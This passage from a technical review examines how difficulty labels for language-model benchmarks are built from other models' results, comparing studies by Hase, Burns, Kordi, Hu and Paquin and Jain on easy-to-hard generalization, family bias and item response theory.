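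Independent labels do not solve the problem that a model may have already trained on the test data. Qwen-72B scored 55.7 percent on StrategyQA's hard items without examples, 85.1 percent with easy examples and 84.9 percent with hard ones, for an SGR of 1.01. Hase and colleagues suspect that it had trained on StrategyQA data. If so, its near-perfect SGR would be weak evidence of generalization.

### Results on the model-based splits

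The next table shows the accuracy of Llama-2-70b on the items that were hard for the small models, again with examples in the prompt. The SGR values are calculated from the accuracies that Hase and colleagues published. They tabulate SGR intervals only for human measures.

| Dataset and type of confidence score | Unsupervised | Easy | Hard | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, no training | 71.9% | 83.7% | 86.4% | 0.81 |
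| ARC, linear probe | 68.9% | 78.1% | 80.5% | 0.79 |
| ARC, QLoRA | 65.9% | 77.1% | 79.2% | 0.84 |
| MMLU, no training | 37.4% | 48.1% | 46.6% | 1.16 |
| StrategyQA, no training | 26.9% | 66.6% | 83.6% | 0.70 |

Questions that the small models found hard were also hard for Llama-2-70b, a model about ten times their size. Without examples, it scored 85.9 percent on all the ARC items, 51.0 on all the MMLU items and 62.4 on all the StrategyQA items, and at least 13 points lower on the hard group in each. Its scores fell much less on questions that human labels marked as hard, to 48.3 percent on MMLU's college questions and 60.9 percent on the StrategyQA questions with the most reasoning steps. Hase and colleagues also found that their difficulty measures correlated only weakly with one another. The small models' labels therefore reflect something that human labels largely miss, which could be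 difficulty that all language models share, weakness in the Llama family, or both.

On ARC, the choice of difficulty labels changed the conclusion slightly. When the labels came from grade level, expert ratings or the required cognitive skill, Llama-2-70b's accuracy on hard items was within 0.2 points whether it was given easy or hard examples. With model-based labels, hard examples gave 2.1 to 2.7 points higher accuracy than easy ones, and the SGR was about 0.8. Question length and answer length, which the study also counts as human measures, gave similar gaps of 2.3 and 1.8 points, so gaps of this size also occur without model-based labels. On MMLU, easy examples gave 1.5 points higher accuracy than hard ones, but the hard group has only about 500 items, so this difference could be chance.

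The StrategyQA results need more caution. The questions have two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50 percent accuracy, yet Llama-2-70b scored 26.9 percent on the hard group without examples, so the items must lead it towards the wrong answer. One plausible reason is that untrained models share a preference for either "yes" or "no". The items on which the small models had the least confidence would then mostly have the other answer, and Llama-2-70b would get them wrong too. A prompt full of hard examples would mostly show that other answer, which could correct the preference without teaching any reasoning. This would also explain why accuracy with hard examples was 83.6 percent on this supposedly difficult group, but only 73.8 percent on the whole test under the reasoning-step split. Hase and colleagues left out answer length as a measure for StrategyQA because it would have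 divided the items exactly into "yes" and "no", and the confidence score may have partly divided them in the same way.

The low starting point also raises the SGR. When Easy is below Hard, any fall in the Unsupervised score brings the ratio closer to 1. If the Unsupervised score on the StrategyQA group had been 60.9 percent, as it was with human labels, and the other two scores had stayed the same, the SGR would have been 5.7 ÷ 22.7 = 0.25 instead of 0.70. Selecting items that untrained models fail can therefore make easy training data look more effective, even when the tested model is not used to select them. There is no sign of this effect on ARC, where the labels from trained copies lowered the Unsupervised score more than the labels from untrained models did.

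### Why the score failed on GSM8K

Hase and colleagues set aside 1,000 GSM8K problems for computing the confidence score, but then did not use the score for that dataset because the 7-billion-parameter models had extremely high loss on it. They note that the measure is valid only with a reasonably good model. This is a floor effect, since models that fail nearly every problem cannot be used to tell harder problems from easier ones.

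Suppose four labellers each solve 2 percent of the problems, independently. All four then fail 0.98⁴ = 92 percent of the items, and a rule based on error rates would have to choose its hard 30 percent at random from these. In the Rasch model, the information that one answer gives about an item's difficulty is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct answer. This is 0.0196 at P = 0.02 and 0.25 at P = 0.5, so such a labeller provides about a thirteenth as much information per answer as one that solves half the problems. Confidence scores avoid exact ties, but the difference between probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.0002 may depend more on the number of digits in the answer than on how hard the problem is.

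The floor depends on the prompt as well as the model's size. Llama-2-70b solved 4.8 percent of GSM8K problems without examples but 56.2 percent with eight worked solutions in its prompt. Small models might have ranked the problems better if they had also written out their reasoning, though this would have taken much more computing. Weak models take little computing to run and are unlikely to be the model under test, but their difficulty rankings may be of little use on the hardest tests, where researchers most need a difficulty split.

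### A ladder of models from one family

At about the same time, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used smaller models to score difficulty in a different way. Their paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, is mainly about what happens when a strong model trains on labels from a weak one. In an appendix, they replaced the weak model's labels with correct ones and varied the difficulty of the training items.

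Their difficulty labels came from a series of base models in the GPT-4 family, which had the same general architecture and pretraining data but differed in pretraining compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. They trained each model on correct labels and recorded which held-out items it got right. An item's difficulty is the compute of the smallest model that answers it correctly, provided that every larger model does too. For example, if only the second of four models, ordered from smallest to largest, gets an item wrong, the item's difficulty is the compute of the third.

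Hase and colleagues tested models from the same family and range of sizes that they had used to label difficulty. The labels therefore fully retain the family's shared weaknesses, and they can retain those of the tested model too, since its own size was used to set them. The rule is also sensitive to chance. Suppose each of four models would get a certain item right 95 percent of the time. There is a 4.75 percent chance that the third model fails and the fourth succeeds, which puts the item at the top level, and a 5 percent chance that the fourth fails, which leaves it with no level. The tasks had two answers, so if no model understood an item, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all four guessed right and the item was placed among the easiest.

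These faults mattered less than they would in a test, because Burns and colleagues used the labels only to select training data. They measured accuracy on an unfiltered test set and kept the number of training items the same at every difficulty cutoff. Accuracy generally rose as they allowed harder training items, though large models often did well after training only on easy ones. For small models, accuracy rose and then fell, generally once the cutoff passed the model's own size. Burns and colleagues attribute the fall to added items that were too hard for the model to fit. The labels make such a pattern likely, because a model of the same size or larger had already failed every item labeled above the model's own level. Because the test set was unfiltered, these results do not show how the models did on hard items specifically.

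Burns and colleagues also asked GPT-4 which of two questions was easier and turned many of these comparisons into a rating for each question. GPT-4 was also the largest model they tested, but here the difficulty labels came from its comparisons instead of from which questions it got wrong. It tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context could make them easier for small models. Generalization looked better with these ratings, but they warn that noise may be the reason, since noisy ratings would put some hard items in the easy training set.

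The chess puzzles had difficulty ratings from human players and needed no labelling model. Models trained on puzzles rated below a cutoff of between 800 and 1,300 did about as well as untrained ones, or slightly worse, on puzzles rated 2,000 or above, so the numerator of the SGR would be around zero or negative. Hase and colleagues found the opposite for ARC, also with human labels, so the task itself can matter a great deal even when no model sets the difficulty.

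The two papers also define success differently. Burns and colleagues measured how far a strong model closed the gap between a trained weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Hase and colleagues started from the untrained strong model instead, because in their experiments it could greatly outperform a trained weaker one. If the gap is measured from the weak model, a strong model can appear to close much of it before learning anything from the training data.

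### Later uses of weaker and earlier models

The models in these experiments all date from 2023 or earlier, but researchers still assume that a weak model's difficulty labels are useful for a strong one. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) checks this assumption by comparing models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. It defines the easy examples for each model as the 63.7, 71.2 and 81.3 percent with the lowest loss, respectively, and reports that examples easy for a small model are likely to be easy for a larger one. Some of this agreement is expected by chance, since a randomly chosen example has an 81.3 percent chance of being in the largest model's easy group. The hard labels carry over less well, because the smallest model's hard group contains 36.3 percent of the examples and the largest model's only 18.7 percent. With these cut-offs, at most about half of the examples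 that are hard for the smallest model can be hard for the largest, and the rest are easy for it.

In theoretical work, a weak model can define difficulty exactly. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses artificial data with easy and hard signals. The hard signals appear with opposite signs, so the weak model's training updates cancel out and it cannot learn them. Difficulty is then independent of the strong model's failures, but only because the mathematical setup determines in advance what the weak model cannot learn.

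*SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) labels a text hard if an earlier version of the same translation system, version 2.0, missed at least one required glossary term when translating it. The share of hard texts ranged from 32.4 percent (German to English) to 63.7 percent (Spanish to Hungarian). The paper concludes that hard examples are more useful for training. Choosing training data by a system's past mistakes makes sense if the aim is to correct them, but some of the advantage may come from targeting those mistakes and not from difficulty in general. Length also affects the label. One of the study's two collections has a median of 83 glossary entries per document. A system that missed 1 percent of terms at random would miss at least one term in 57 percent of documents that long, but in only 2 percent of texts with two terms.

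Later studies have tested whether easy training data works as well as Hase and colleagues suggested. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) measures difficulty by graph size and finds that training on small graphs helps with large ones under every method except plain fine-tuning. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual datasets make such methods look too good because they often have balanced training labels, a well-defined answer to every question and no feature more prominent than truth. No technique they tried was reliable on datasets that lacked one of these properties. Their concern about balance applies to the StrategyQA result, where an uneven mix of "yes" and "no" answers could account for much of the difference between easy and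 hard examples. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* uses difficulty labels from thousands of models instead of four and finds that generalization across difficulty levels is often limited.

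## Difficulty from thousands of leaderboard models: the 2025 study of Kordi and colleagues

When four models label difficulty, a single model related to the tested one supplies a quarter of the evidence. Running a panel of thousands would normally cost far too much, but Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, had already tested thousands for its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. It published each model's result on each question. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi and colleagues scraped these results and used them to label difficulty, with between 4,354 and 5,870 models per dataset.

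Kordi and colleagues chose a large panel because they distrusted both human measures of difficulty and labels from a handful of models. Models can struggle with tasks that people find easy, such as counting, and a model's confidence may not match its ability. Preventing circularity was not their reason. They found that training only on easy items, or only on hard ones, did not consistently improve performance at other levels of difficulty, which is nearly the opposite of what Hase and colleagues had concluded in 2024.

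### From scraped results to ten difficulty levels

The study used six datasets. The last column of the table is the number of items divided by ten.

| Dataset | Content | Items | Labelling models | Items per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Expert-level multiple choice in many subjects | 12,032 | 4,359 | 1,203 |
| BBH | A mixture of reasoning tasks | 5,250 | 4,354 | 525 |
| MATH | Competition problems, hardest official level only | 1,324 | 4,437 | 132 |
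| GSM8K | School math word problems | 1,319 | 5,870 | 132 |
| ARC | School science questions | 1,170 | 5,611 | 117 |
| MuSR | Questions about long stories, such as murder mysteries | 756 | 4,433 | 76 |

For each dataset, Kordi and colleagues fitted the one-parameter IRT model, sorted the items by estimated difficulty and divided them into ten equal levels, from 0 (easiest) to 9 (hardest). They also tried IRT models with more parameters, but the results were unsatisfactory. The four-parameter model allows for items that even the best solver may fail. It placed questions that no model had solved at levels 4 and 5, in the middle of the scale, because a low maximum chance of success explains universal failure as well as high difficulty does. In the one-parameter model, only high difficulty can explain such failure. When every model has answered every item, the one-parameter model ranks items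 by error rate, so each leaderboard entry counts equally in determining the difficulty labels.

They then trained seven instruction-tuned models, which their developers had already taught to follow requests. Four were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and three were Llama models with 1 to 8 billion (two from version 3.2, one from 3.1). They trained a fresh copy of each model on the items of one level, making five passes through the items and updating all the model's parameters. They then tested the copy on the other nine levels. The reported gain on each level is the copy's accuracy minus that of the original model when given no examples.

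### Gains near the training level and losses further away

Gains were largest when the training and test difficulty levels were close together. They shrank as the distance grew, and eventually the trained copies did worse than the original model. This happened both from easy to hard and from hard to easy. Kordi and colleagues describe the pattern as broadly consistent across the seven models.

The results varied a good deal between datasets, however. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 14B did well on neighbouring easy levels after training on level 0, but its performance dropped quickly from level 5 upwards. On BBH, training on the hardest levels made it worse at easy questions. On ARC, training at any level had almost no effect. On GSM8K, the Qwen2.5 models generalized moderately and the Llama models hardly at all.

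Individual results on the smaller datasets are imprecise. If training changes the outcome on a fifth of the items in a level, half for better and half for worse, the standard error of the measured gain is √(0.2 ÷ n), where n is the number of items. That is 1.3 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, 4.1 on ARC and 5.1 on MuSR. The training sets are just as small. Kordi and colleagues left two further datasets, IFEval and GPQA-Extended, out of their main results because with fewer than 55 items per level the models showed no meaningful sign of learning the tasks. MuSR has only slightly more, about 76. A trend that recurs over many pairs of levels and several models is more reliable than any one gain, and MMLU-Pro and BBH provide most of the evidence.

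On MATH, training on the solutions supplied with the dataset lowered the accuracy of every model. Kordi and colleagues therefore sampled many answers from Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B and replaced the supplied solutions with correct samples where they had them. Problems that the sampling model never solved presumably kept their original solutions, and these problems would be most common in the hardest levels. Hard training data would then contain more of the harmful solutions, which could make hard-to-easy generalization on MATH look worse than it is. The tested models' own failures also affect the experiment this way, through the training text instead of the difficulty labels.

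### Were the tested models in the pool?

Kordi and colleagues based their difficulty labels on every model with leaderboard results on a dataset, so whether the seven tested models were included depends on dates. ARC and GSM8K belonged to the leaderboard's first edition, which Hugging Face replaced in June 2024. The tested models came out later, Llama 3.1 in July and Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 in September, so presumably none of them contributed to the labels for those two datasets. The other four datasets belonged to the second edition, which was still accepting models at that time, so the tested models very probably contributed to their labels.

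Their own results barely affect the labels either way, because one model among 4,354 can change an item's error rate by at most 0.023 percentage points. Of the four sources of failure, the weakness specific to one model (u) and the noise in one run (e) therefore have almost no effect on the labels.

Family weakness (f) is another matter, because a pool of thousands does not contain thousands of independent models. Anyone could submit a model to the leaderboard, and many entries are fine-tuned or merged copies of a few popular base models, Llama and Qwen among them. The study gives no breakdown of the pool by family. The invented variances from the earlier example show why the breakdown matters more than the total. If the evaluated model's family makes up a share s of a very large pool, the covariance between the labels and the model's own failures is 0.4 + 0.2s, and the family contributes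 0.2s of it. The fraction of the hard group's measured hardness that comes from family weakness is therefore

0.2s ÷ (0.4 + 0.2s) = s ÷ (2 + s).

This fraction is 5 percent if the family makes up a tenth of the pool, 11 percent if it makes up a quarter and 20 percent if it makes up half. The value for a quarter is exactly one ninth, which is also what the same variances gave for one relative on Hase and colleagues' panel of four. Adding thousands of models in the same proportions does not change the fraction.

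To test how stable their labels were, Kordi and colleagues refitted the IRT model on random subsets of 25, 50 and 75 percent of the pool. The new difficulty rankings correlated with the original at 0.998 or higher. Even the smallest subsets had more than a thousand models, so the pool is much larger than necessary to average out chance. But a random quarter of the pool has roughly the same mix of model families as the whole, so the correlation would be just as high if half the entries were copies of Llama. A more informative test would remove every descendant of Llama, refit, and then do the same for Qwen. This would require no new model runs, only a record of which base model each entry came from.

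The Llama models were the ones that failed to generalize on GSM8K, which could be due to the family effect. The GSM8K pool predates Qwen2.5 and probably contains many more relatives of Llama than of Qwen, so its hard levels may contain more of the questions that Llama models in particular get wrong. But Qwen2.5's earlier training on mathematics is at least as likely an explanation.

Residual dependence also distorts this study's results less than it would distort a plain report of accuracy on hard items. The gain compares the trained and untrained versions of one model on the same items, so a weakness that both versions share lowers both scores and largely cancels out. It can still affect the result if training fixes family weaknesses more or less easily than it fixes failures on items that are hard for all models.

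### The check on Qwen3

Kordi and colleagues checked whether the labels held for models outside the pool by testing two later models, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 30B-A3B, without training them on the datasets. Accuracy fell consistently from the easier levels to the harder ones. The labels were not based on these models' results, so the models' own chance failures and quirks cannot explain the decline.

Qwen3's accuracy would fall with either clean or contaminated labels, so the decline does not show that the labels are free of family weakness. In the earlier worked example, the evaluated model did worse than average on the hard group under every choice of labels, including labels from its siblings alone. Qwen3 comes from the same developer as Qwen2.5, whose models and fine-tuned copies were probably in the second-edition pools, and the two generations may share weaknesses. It would be more informative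 to compare how steeply accuracy falls for Qwen3 and for an equally able model with few or no relatives in the pool.

Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) made roughly this kind of comparison in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, testing six large models on GSM8K with difficulty labels from the first edition of the leaderboard. As difficulty rose, performance declined most gradually for Claude 3 Opus, a proprietary model whose family is absent from the leaderboard of open models, and most steeply for Qwen1.5-110B. Weaknesses shared within a model family would produce this order, but so would differences in ability, because a stronger model may solve nearly everything and so have little room to decline.

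### Agreement with human measures

Kordi and colleagues also compared their IRT scores with the kinds of human measures that Hase and colleagues had used. Most of the rank correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3. The highest were 0.56 for answer length on MATH, 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps on GSM8K, and 0.42 for question length on BBH. But the number of steps had a correlation of −0.08 with difficulty on MATH, and answer length had a correlation of −0.28 on MMLU-Pro. The figure of 0.56 is doubtful, because the paper's appendix omits it from the moderate correlations and describes the correlations for answer length as consistently negative.

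Kordi and colleagues infer that what makes a task hard for language models differs from what people consider hard. The MATH figure for reasoning steps is weak support for this, because the leaderboard used only the hardest of that dataset's five official levels. A measure that separates the levels well could still fail to rank problems within one.

Individual items show other ways a question can end up rated hard. One third-grade ARC question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It landed in the hardest level, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. The leaderboard scores ARC by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, rather than asking for a written answer, so a model can miss the item because the correct option is worded in an unlikely way. A high-school statistics question in MMLU-Pro's hardest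 level asks for the minimum sample size for a poll. The calculation gives 1,536.64, and the ten options include both 1,536 and 1,537, so much of the difficulty may lie in the rounding.

Both examples belong to g, the difficulty that all models share, so adding models to the pool does not remove them. The same is true of wrong answer keys, although these seem to be a minor problem here. Kordi and colleagues reviewed samples from the hardest levels and found no systematic mislabelling. In the GSM8K level they reviewed, they found five mislabelled questions, less than 4 percent of that level.

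### Choosing the panel to match people

Ding and colleagues had tried to bring leaderboard labels closer to human difficulty. Three of the six datasets in their benchmark use human results, from competition mathematics, programming contests and chess puzzles. The other three (GSM8K, ARC and Winogrande, a test of common sense) use results from the Open LLM Leaderboard and an IRT model. For multiple-choice items, they preferred a version of the IRT model that allows for guessing. Each item's score comes with an estimate of its uncertainty, which a researcher could use to leave doubtful items out of both groups.

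According to Kordi and colleagues, Ding and colleagues did not include every available model in their panel. Ding and colleagues used a greedy search, which improves a selection one step at a time, to find a subset of models whose difficulty rankings best matched those of human annotators. This helps with weaknesses that all language models share but people do not, which a larger pool cannot address. Such weaknesses lower a model's agreement with the annotators, so the search favours models in which they are less visible. The search does not protect against weaknesses shared within a model family, since the models that best match people could all come from the same family. It also requires human judgements, which the scraped labels were meant to replace.

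To check the labels, Ding and colleagues showed 50 people pairs of problems and asked which was harder. Each dataset had 100 pairs, and each pair received five votes. The majority agreed with the labels on 94.2 percent of the GSM8K pairs, 73.7 percent of the ARC pairs and 73.4 percent of the Winogrande pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. If the judgements that guided the choice of panel overlapped with those used in the check, these figures are too high, because the same data was used for selecting and testing, a practice Kriegeskorte and colleagues objected to. Many participants also reported trouble ranking the ARC and Winogrande pairs, so some of the disagreement may be noise in the votes.

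The agreement on ARC is better than the weak correlations with school grade would suggest. Matching 73.7 percent of pairs and missing 26.3 percent is equivalent to a Kendall rank correlation of 0.47, the difference between the two shares. People's direct comparisons of questions may be a better measure of difficulty than grade labels or word counts, so some of the gap between human and machine difficulty that Kordi and colleagues report could come from crude human measures.

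Ding and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on competition mathematics and on GSM8K, and small GPT-2 models on chess, at seven levels of difficulty. They subtracted from each result the accuracy of a copy trained on the same number of randomly chosen items. In all three cases, training helped most when the training and test difficulty were similar. The mathematics and chess labels came from human results, and the GSM8K labels came from open models, which do not include GPT-3.5 Turbo. None of these labels were based on the tested model's own failures, so circularity is unlikely to explain the similar pattern in the 2025 study.

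### Why the conclusion differs from that of 2024

Kordi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their model-based labels, their finer difficulty levels and their wider range of benchmarks. The labels can account for only part of it, because Hase and colleagues also tried labels from small models and still found that easy data recovered about 80 percent of the benefit of hard data on ARC.

The two studies also define success differently. The SGR from 2024 is the gain from easy training as a share of the gain from hard training, whereas the 2025 study reports the gain itself. Suppose a model scores 40 percent on hard items without training, 42 after easy training and 42.5 after hard training. The SGR is 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8, which suggests strong generalization, but a gain of 2 points suggests almost none. The ARC results may differ for this reason. If newer models gain almost nothing from training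 at any difficulty level, easy data has almost no gain to reproduce, and the 2025 result neither confirms nor contradicts the 2024 one.

Newer models have less to gain from easy examples, partly because of their earlier training. Llama-2-70b, the main model in the 2024 study, had no instruction tuning, and even prompts with trivial questions raised its score on college science considerably. The seven models in the 2025 study had already learned to follow instructions and produce answers in the expected form, so their baseline scores already reflected much of what Llama-2-70b gained from easy examples.

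The training itself may have lowered accuracy in the later study. Hase and colleagues mostly put up to ten examples in a prompt or trained a small add-on to the model. The later study changed every parameter during five passes through 76 or 132 items, which can make a model lose useful behavior. The wrong training text can also lower accuracy regardless of difficulty, as happened with the MATH solutions. The study did not train a copy on a random mixture of the same size, as *Easy2Hard-Bench* did, so it can't show how much of each loss comes from fine-tuning in general. Its comparison of near and far levels still shows that distance matters, but the claim that some training is worse than none could depend on the training method.

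Reinforcement learning gives different results again. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* trained models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters using GRPO, which samples several answers to a problem and rewards the better ones. On GSM8K and MATH, training only on the easier problems gave the same accuracy at every level of difficulty as training on all of them, with about 45 percent of the training steps. But Kordi and colleagues cite an experiment by Pikus and colleagues (2025) in which GRPO worked best on the hardest examples, so the training method alone doesn't determine which data works best. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* reports that no level of difficulty is best in general and that the best level depends on the size of the training set. That size varied sixteenfold between datasets in the study by Kordi and colleagues.

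The width of the groups also matters. Hase and colleagues compared the easiest 30 percent of items with the hardest 30 percent for their model-based labels. If difficulty follows a normal distribution, the averages of these groups are 2.3 standard deviations apart, while those of the easiest and hardest tenths are 3.5 apart. Both studies could be right if generalization weakens gradually as the difference in difficulty grows, and Kordi and colleagues note that Hase and colleagues had observed smaller benefits when that difference was large. Averaging the 2025 results over training levels 0 to 2 and test levels 7 to 9 would give a fairer comparison.

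Items of similar difficulty may also be similar in content. BBH combines many kinds of task, and one of its easiest items asks for the value of a short logical expression made of "true", "false", "and" and "not". If most such expressions are in the lowest levels, a model trained on those levels gets practice with logical expressions, and its poor results at level 9 partly reflect a change of task. The same problem could arise with school subjects in MMLU-Pro and with the style of each contest in competition mathematics. Dividing the items into ten levels within each task or subject, then combining each level across tasks, would keep the content roughly constant while difficulty changed.

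### The case for defining difficulty and competence together

IRT estimates difficulty and ability from each other. Hu, Zhang and colleagues defend this mutual dependence as "not a flaw but the core design" in *EIP*, a method presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. In their view, a question is hard when enough competent models fail it, and a model is competent when it solves questions that other strong models cannot. Neither score requires an outside label, and if competent models consistently solve a question, that refutes the claim that it is hard.

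Their method, Empirical Interaction Propagation, does not use an IRT formula. It repeatedly updates a difficulty score d for each of Q questions and a competence score c for each of M models:

d(q) = (1 − α) ÷ Q + α × Σ c(m) ÷ F(m), summed over the models that failed q

c(m) = (1 − α) ÷ M + α × Σ d(q) ÷ S(q), summed over the models' solved questions

Here F(m) is the number of questions that model m failed, and S(q) is the number of models that solved question q. Each model's competence is divided among the questions it failed, and each question's difficulty is divided among the models that solved it. The constant α is between 0 and 1. The first term in each line guarantees that the scores converge to a single solution.

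Hu and colleagues applied this to 30 models and 35,550 questions. The resulting difficulty rankings agreed with the consensus of human evaluators 90.0 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for a simple ranking and 50.0 percent for one-parameter IRT. Agreement fell to 38.6 percent when they used only models with 50 billion parameters or more, so a pool of similar models can give quite different labels. They report that rankings from diverse or open-weight groups of models stay close to those from the full pool.

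Kordi and colleagues built the method to rank the models in the pool, and mutual definition suits that purpose. Two models with the same accuracy may differ in how many hard questions they solve, and a ranking that weights questions by difficulty can reflect this. The ranking summarizes one fixed table of results, so there is no separate finding that the difficulty labels could contaminate. The same scores can also help a test-maker discard questions that every model solves.

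The defence does not cover reporting how one member of the pool performs on hard items, as a study of easy-to-hard generalization does. In a plain error rate over 30 models, each model has a thirtieth of the weight. Under the update rule above, a strong model can have much more. If two models have equal competence but one failed 1,000 questions and the other 10,000, each failure of the first adds ten times as much to a question's difficulty. The strongest models, which researchers most often want to evaluate, therefore have the most influence on which questions count as hard for them. Kordi and colleagues also estimate difficulty and ability together, but their pool has thousands of equally weighted models, so each has almost no influence on the difficulty scores used to evaluate it. With a pool of 30, researchers can get the same protection by calculating the difficulty scores without the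 evaluated model and keeping them fixed when they test it.

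## Model generations and families compared on MMLU

When Kordi and colleagues refitted their difficulty scores on random subsets of the leaderboard, the rankings barely changed, but every subset had about the same mix of models. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) varied the mix by scoring the questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, once with early models and once with later ones. They also looked for questions that were unusually hard or easy for particular model families. Their results help show what researchers lose when they label difficulty with older models, or models from one other family, to keep the evaluated model out of the labels.

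### How the audit scored difficulty

Paquin and Jain mainly wanted to find out whether a single MMLU score measures a single ability. They collected the answers of 1,000 open-weight models (which anyone can download) to all 14,042 test questions, again from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Ability in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) correlated at 0.965 with ability in the other subjects, so the two abilities are closely related but not identical.

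The pool's 1,000 entries include 869 distinct models but only 50 combinations of base family and size, and 319 of the entries served as the Llama group. If Llama models made up a similar share of the ARC and GSM8K pools that Kordi and colleagues used, the earlier formula s ÷ (2 + s), with its invented variances, gives 0.319 ÷ 2.319, so about 14 percent of the hard group's measured hardness for a Llama model would come from family weakness.

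Paquin and Jain used the two-parameter version of item response theory,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where a is the item's discrimination, meaning how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The difficulty b is still the ability at which the chance is 50 percent, but the items no longer rank by error rate. Take two items that a model of average ability (θ = 0) solves 60 percent of the time. If a is 1, the difficulty is −0.41. If a is 0.2, it is −2.03, and the item looks much easier. Refitting the data with the one-parameter model gave difficulties that correlated at only 0.894 with the originals. Two research teams could therefore start from the same answers and put noticeably different items in the hard group.

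Paquin and Jain measured the noise in the scores by randomly dividing the models into two halves and scoring the items separately with each. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.9921. But comparing random halves, like the random subsets that Kordi and colleagues used, doesn't show whether the same items would be hard for a different kind of model.

### Early and later models

Difficulty scores from an early and a later cohort of models correlated at 0.832. The early cohort had 99 models, from the Pythia, Falcon and Llama-2 families. The later one had 606, including Llama-3, Qwen2, Phi-3, Gemma, Mixtral and Yi-1.5 models.

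Even if both cohorts found exactly the same items hard, noise would keep the correlation below 1. Paquin and Jain put the highest attainable value at 0.967, and 0.832 is 86 percent of that. The standard formula for such a ceiling is

ceiling = √(reliability of the early scores × reliability of the later scores).

For 500 models, the reliability is the correlation between the random halves, 0.9921. For a pool k times that size, the Spearman–Brown formula gives

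reliability = k × 0.9921 ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × 0.9921).

This comes to 0.961 for 99 models and 0.993 for 606, so the ceiling would be √(0.961 × 0.993) = 0.977. The published ceiling is slightly lower, perhaps because the early models were weaker and each provided less information about an item's difficulty (the floor effect). With either ceiling, noise explains only a small part of the shortfall, and most of it is real disagreement about which items are hard.

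Suppose an item counts as hard if its score is above the 70th percentile, and the early and later scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.832. The probability that an item is hard by both sets of scores is then 0.219. Since 30 percent of items are hard by the early scores, 0.219 ÷ 0.30 = 73 percent of those would also be hard by the later scores. At the ceiling correlation of 0.967, the share would be 88 percent. On MMLU, 4,213 items would be hard by the early scores, and about 1,140 of them would not be hard by the later scores. Noise alone would account for about 500 of these.

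Nearly all the dropped items would land in the middle of the later ranking. Only about 1 percent of the early hard group would fall among the easiest 30 percent for later models. A study that compares the hardest 30 percent with the easiest 30 percent, as Hase and colleagues did, would therefore rarely put a hard item in the easy group or an easy item in the hard group. It would lose some contrast, however, because the hard group would average 0.832 × 1.159 = 0.96 standard deviations above the mean on the later scores, compared with 1.16 if the study had chosen the group using those scores. A study that sorts items into ten narrow levels, as Kordi and colleagues did, would misplace many more items. These figures are rough because the actual difficulties, which run from −5.00 to 7.12, are not exactly normally distributed.

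It is also hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the models' age, because the later cohort has a different mix of families and generally stronger models. Llama appears in both cohorts, which may have raised the correlation. Comparing Llama-2 with Llama-3 would show the effect of a new generation within one family, and comparing Llama-3 with Qwen2 would show the effect of a different family at about the same date.

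Wrong answer keys also make the cohorts agree more than they should, because an item with a wrong key looks hard for every model. Paquin and Jain matched 5,984 of their items to a published re-annotation of MMLU, which marked 374 of them as faulty. The faulty items had an average difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the others. If difficulties are roughly normal with the standard deviation of 2.24 found for the whole test, about 62 percent of the faulty items would be in the hardest 30 percent of items. They would make up about 13 percent of that group, twice their share of the test. Using older models to label difficulty would not remove them.

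### Testing whether an item is harder for one family

A correlation over the whole test does not identify the items on which model families differ. To find those items, Paquin and Jain used the Mantel-Haenszel test, which Holland and Thayer applied to educational testing in 1988. It checks for differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that an item is harder for one group than for another group of equal overall ability. Educational testers use it to find questions that disadvantage, for example, speakers of a particular first language. Paquin and Jain used it to compare model families instead of groups of people.

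1. Choose a reference family and a comparison family. Paquin and Jain used the 319 Llama models as the reference and compared Mixtral, Solar and Yi models with them in turn.
2. Sort the models into ten bands by overall ability, so that each model is compared only with others of about the same strength.
3. Take one item. In each band, count the reference models that got it right (A) and wrong (B), the comparison models that got it right (C) and wrong (D), and the total of all four (T).
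4. Combine the bands into a single odds ratio, α = Σ(A × D ÷ T) ÷ Σ(B × C ÷ T). A value of 1 means that the item is equally hard for both families at equal ability. A value above 1 means that it is harder for the comparison family.
5. Grade the size of the difference. The usual scale is Δ = −2.35 × ln α. By convention, grade A (negligible) means that Δ is less than 1 in size or not statistically significant. Grade C (large) means that it is at least 1.5 and significantly more than 1. Grade B covers the cases in between.

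Suppose that in every band, 60 percent of Llama models and 40 percent of Mixtral models solve an item. The odds of success are 1.5 for Llama and 0.667 for Mixtral, so α is 2.25 and Δ is −1.91, which is large enough for grade C. If Mixtral's success rate were just under 50 percent, the item would barely reach grade B.

In comparisons with Llama, 42.9 percent of the items were graded B or C for Mixtral, 44.9 percent for Solar and 30.2 percent for Yi. In all three comparisons, 4,714 items, or 34 percent of the test, received an A. If the grades had been independent across comparisons, 0.571 × 0.551 × 0.698 = 22 percent would have received three As. The same items therefore tend to be graded B or C in more than one comparison, and one likely reason is that all three include Llama. An item that is unusually hard or easy for Llama models will tend to get a B or C against every other family.

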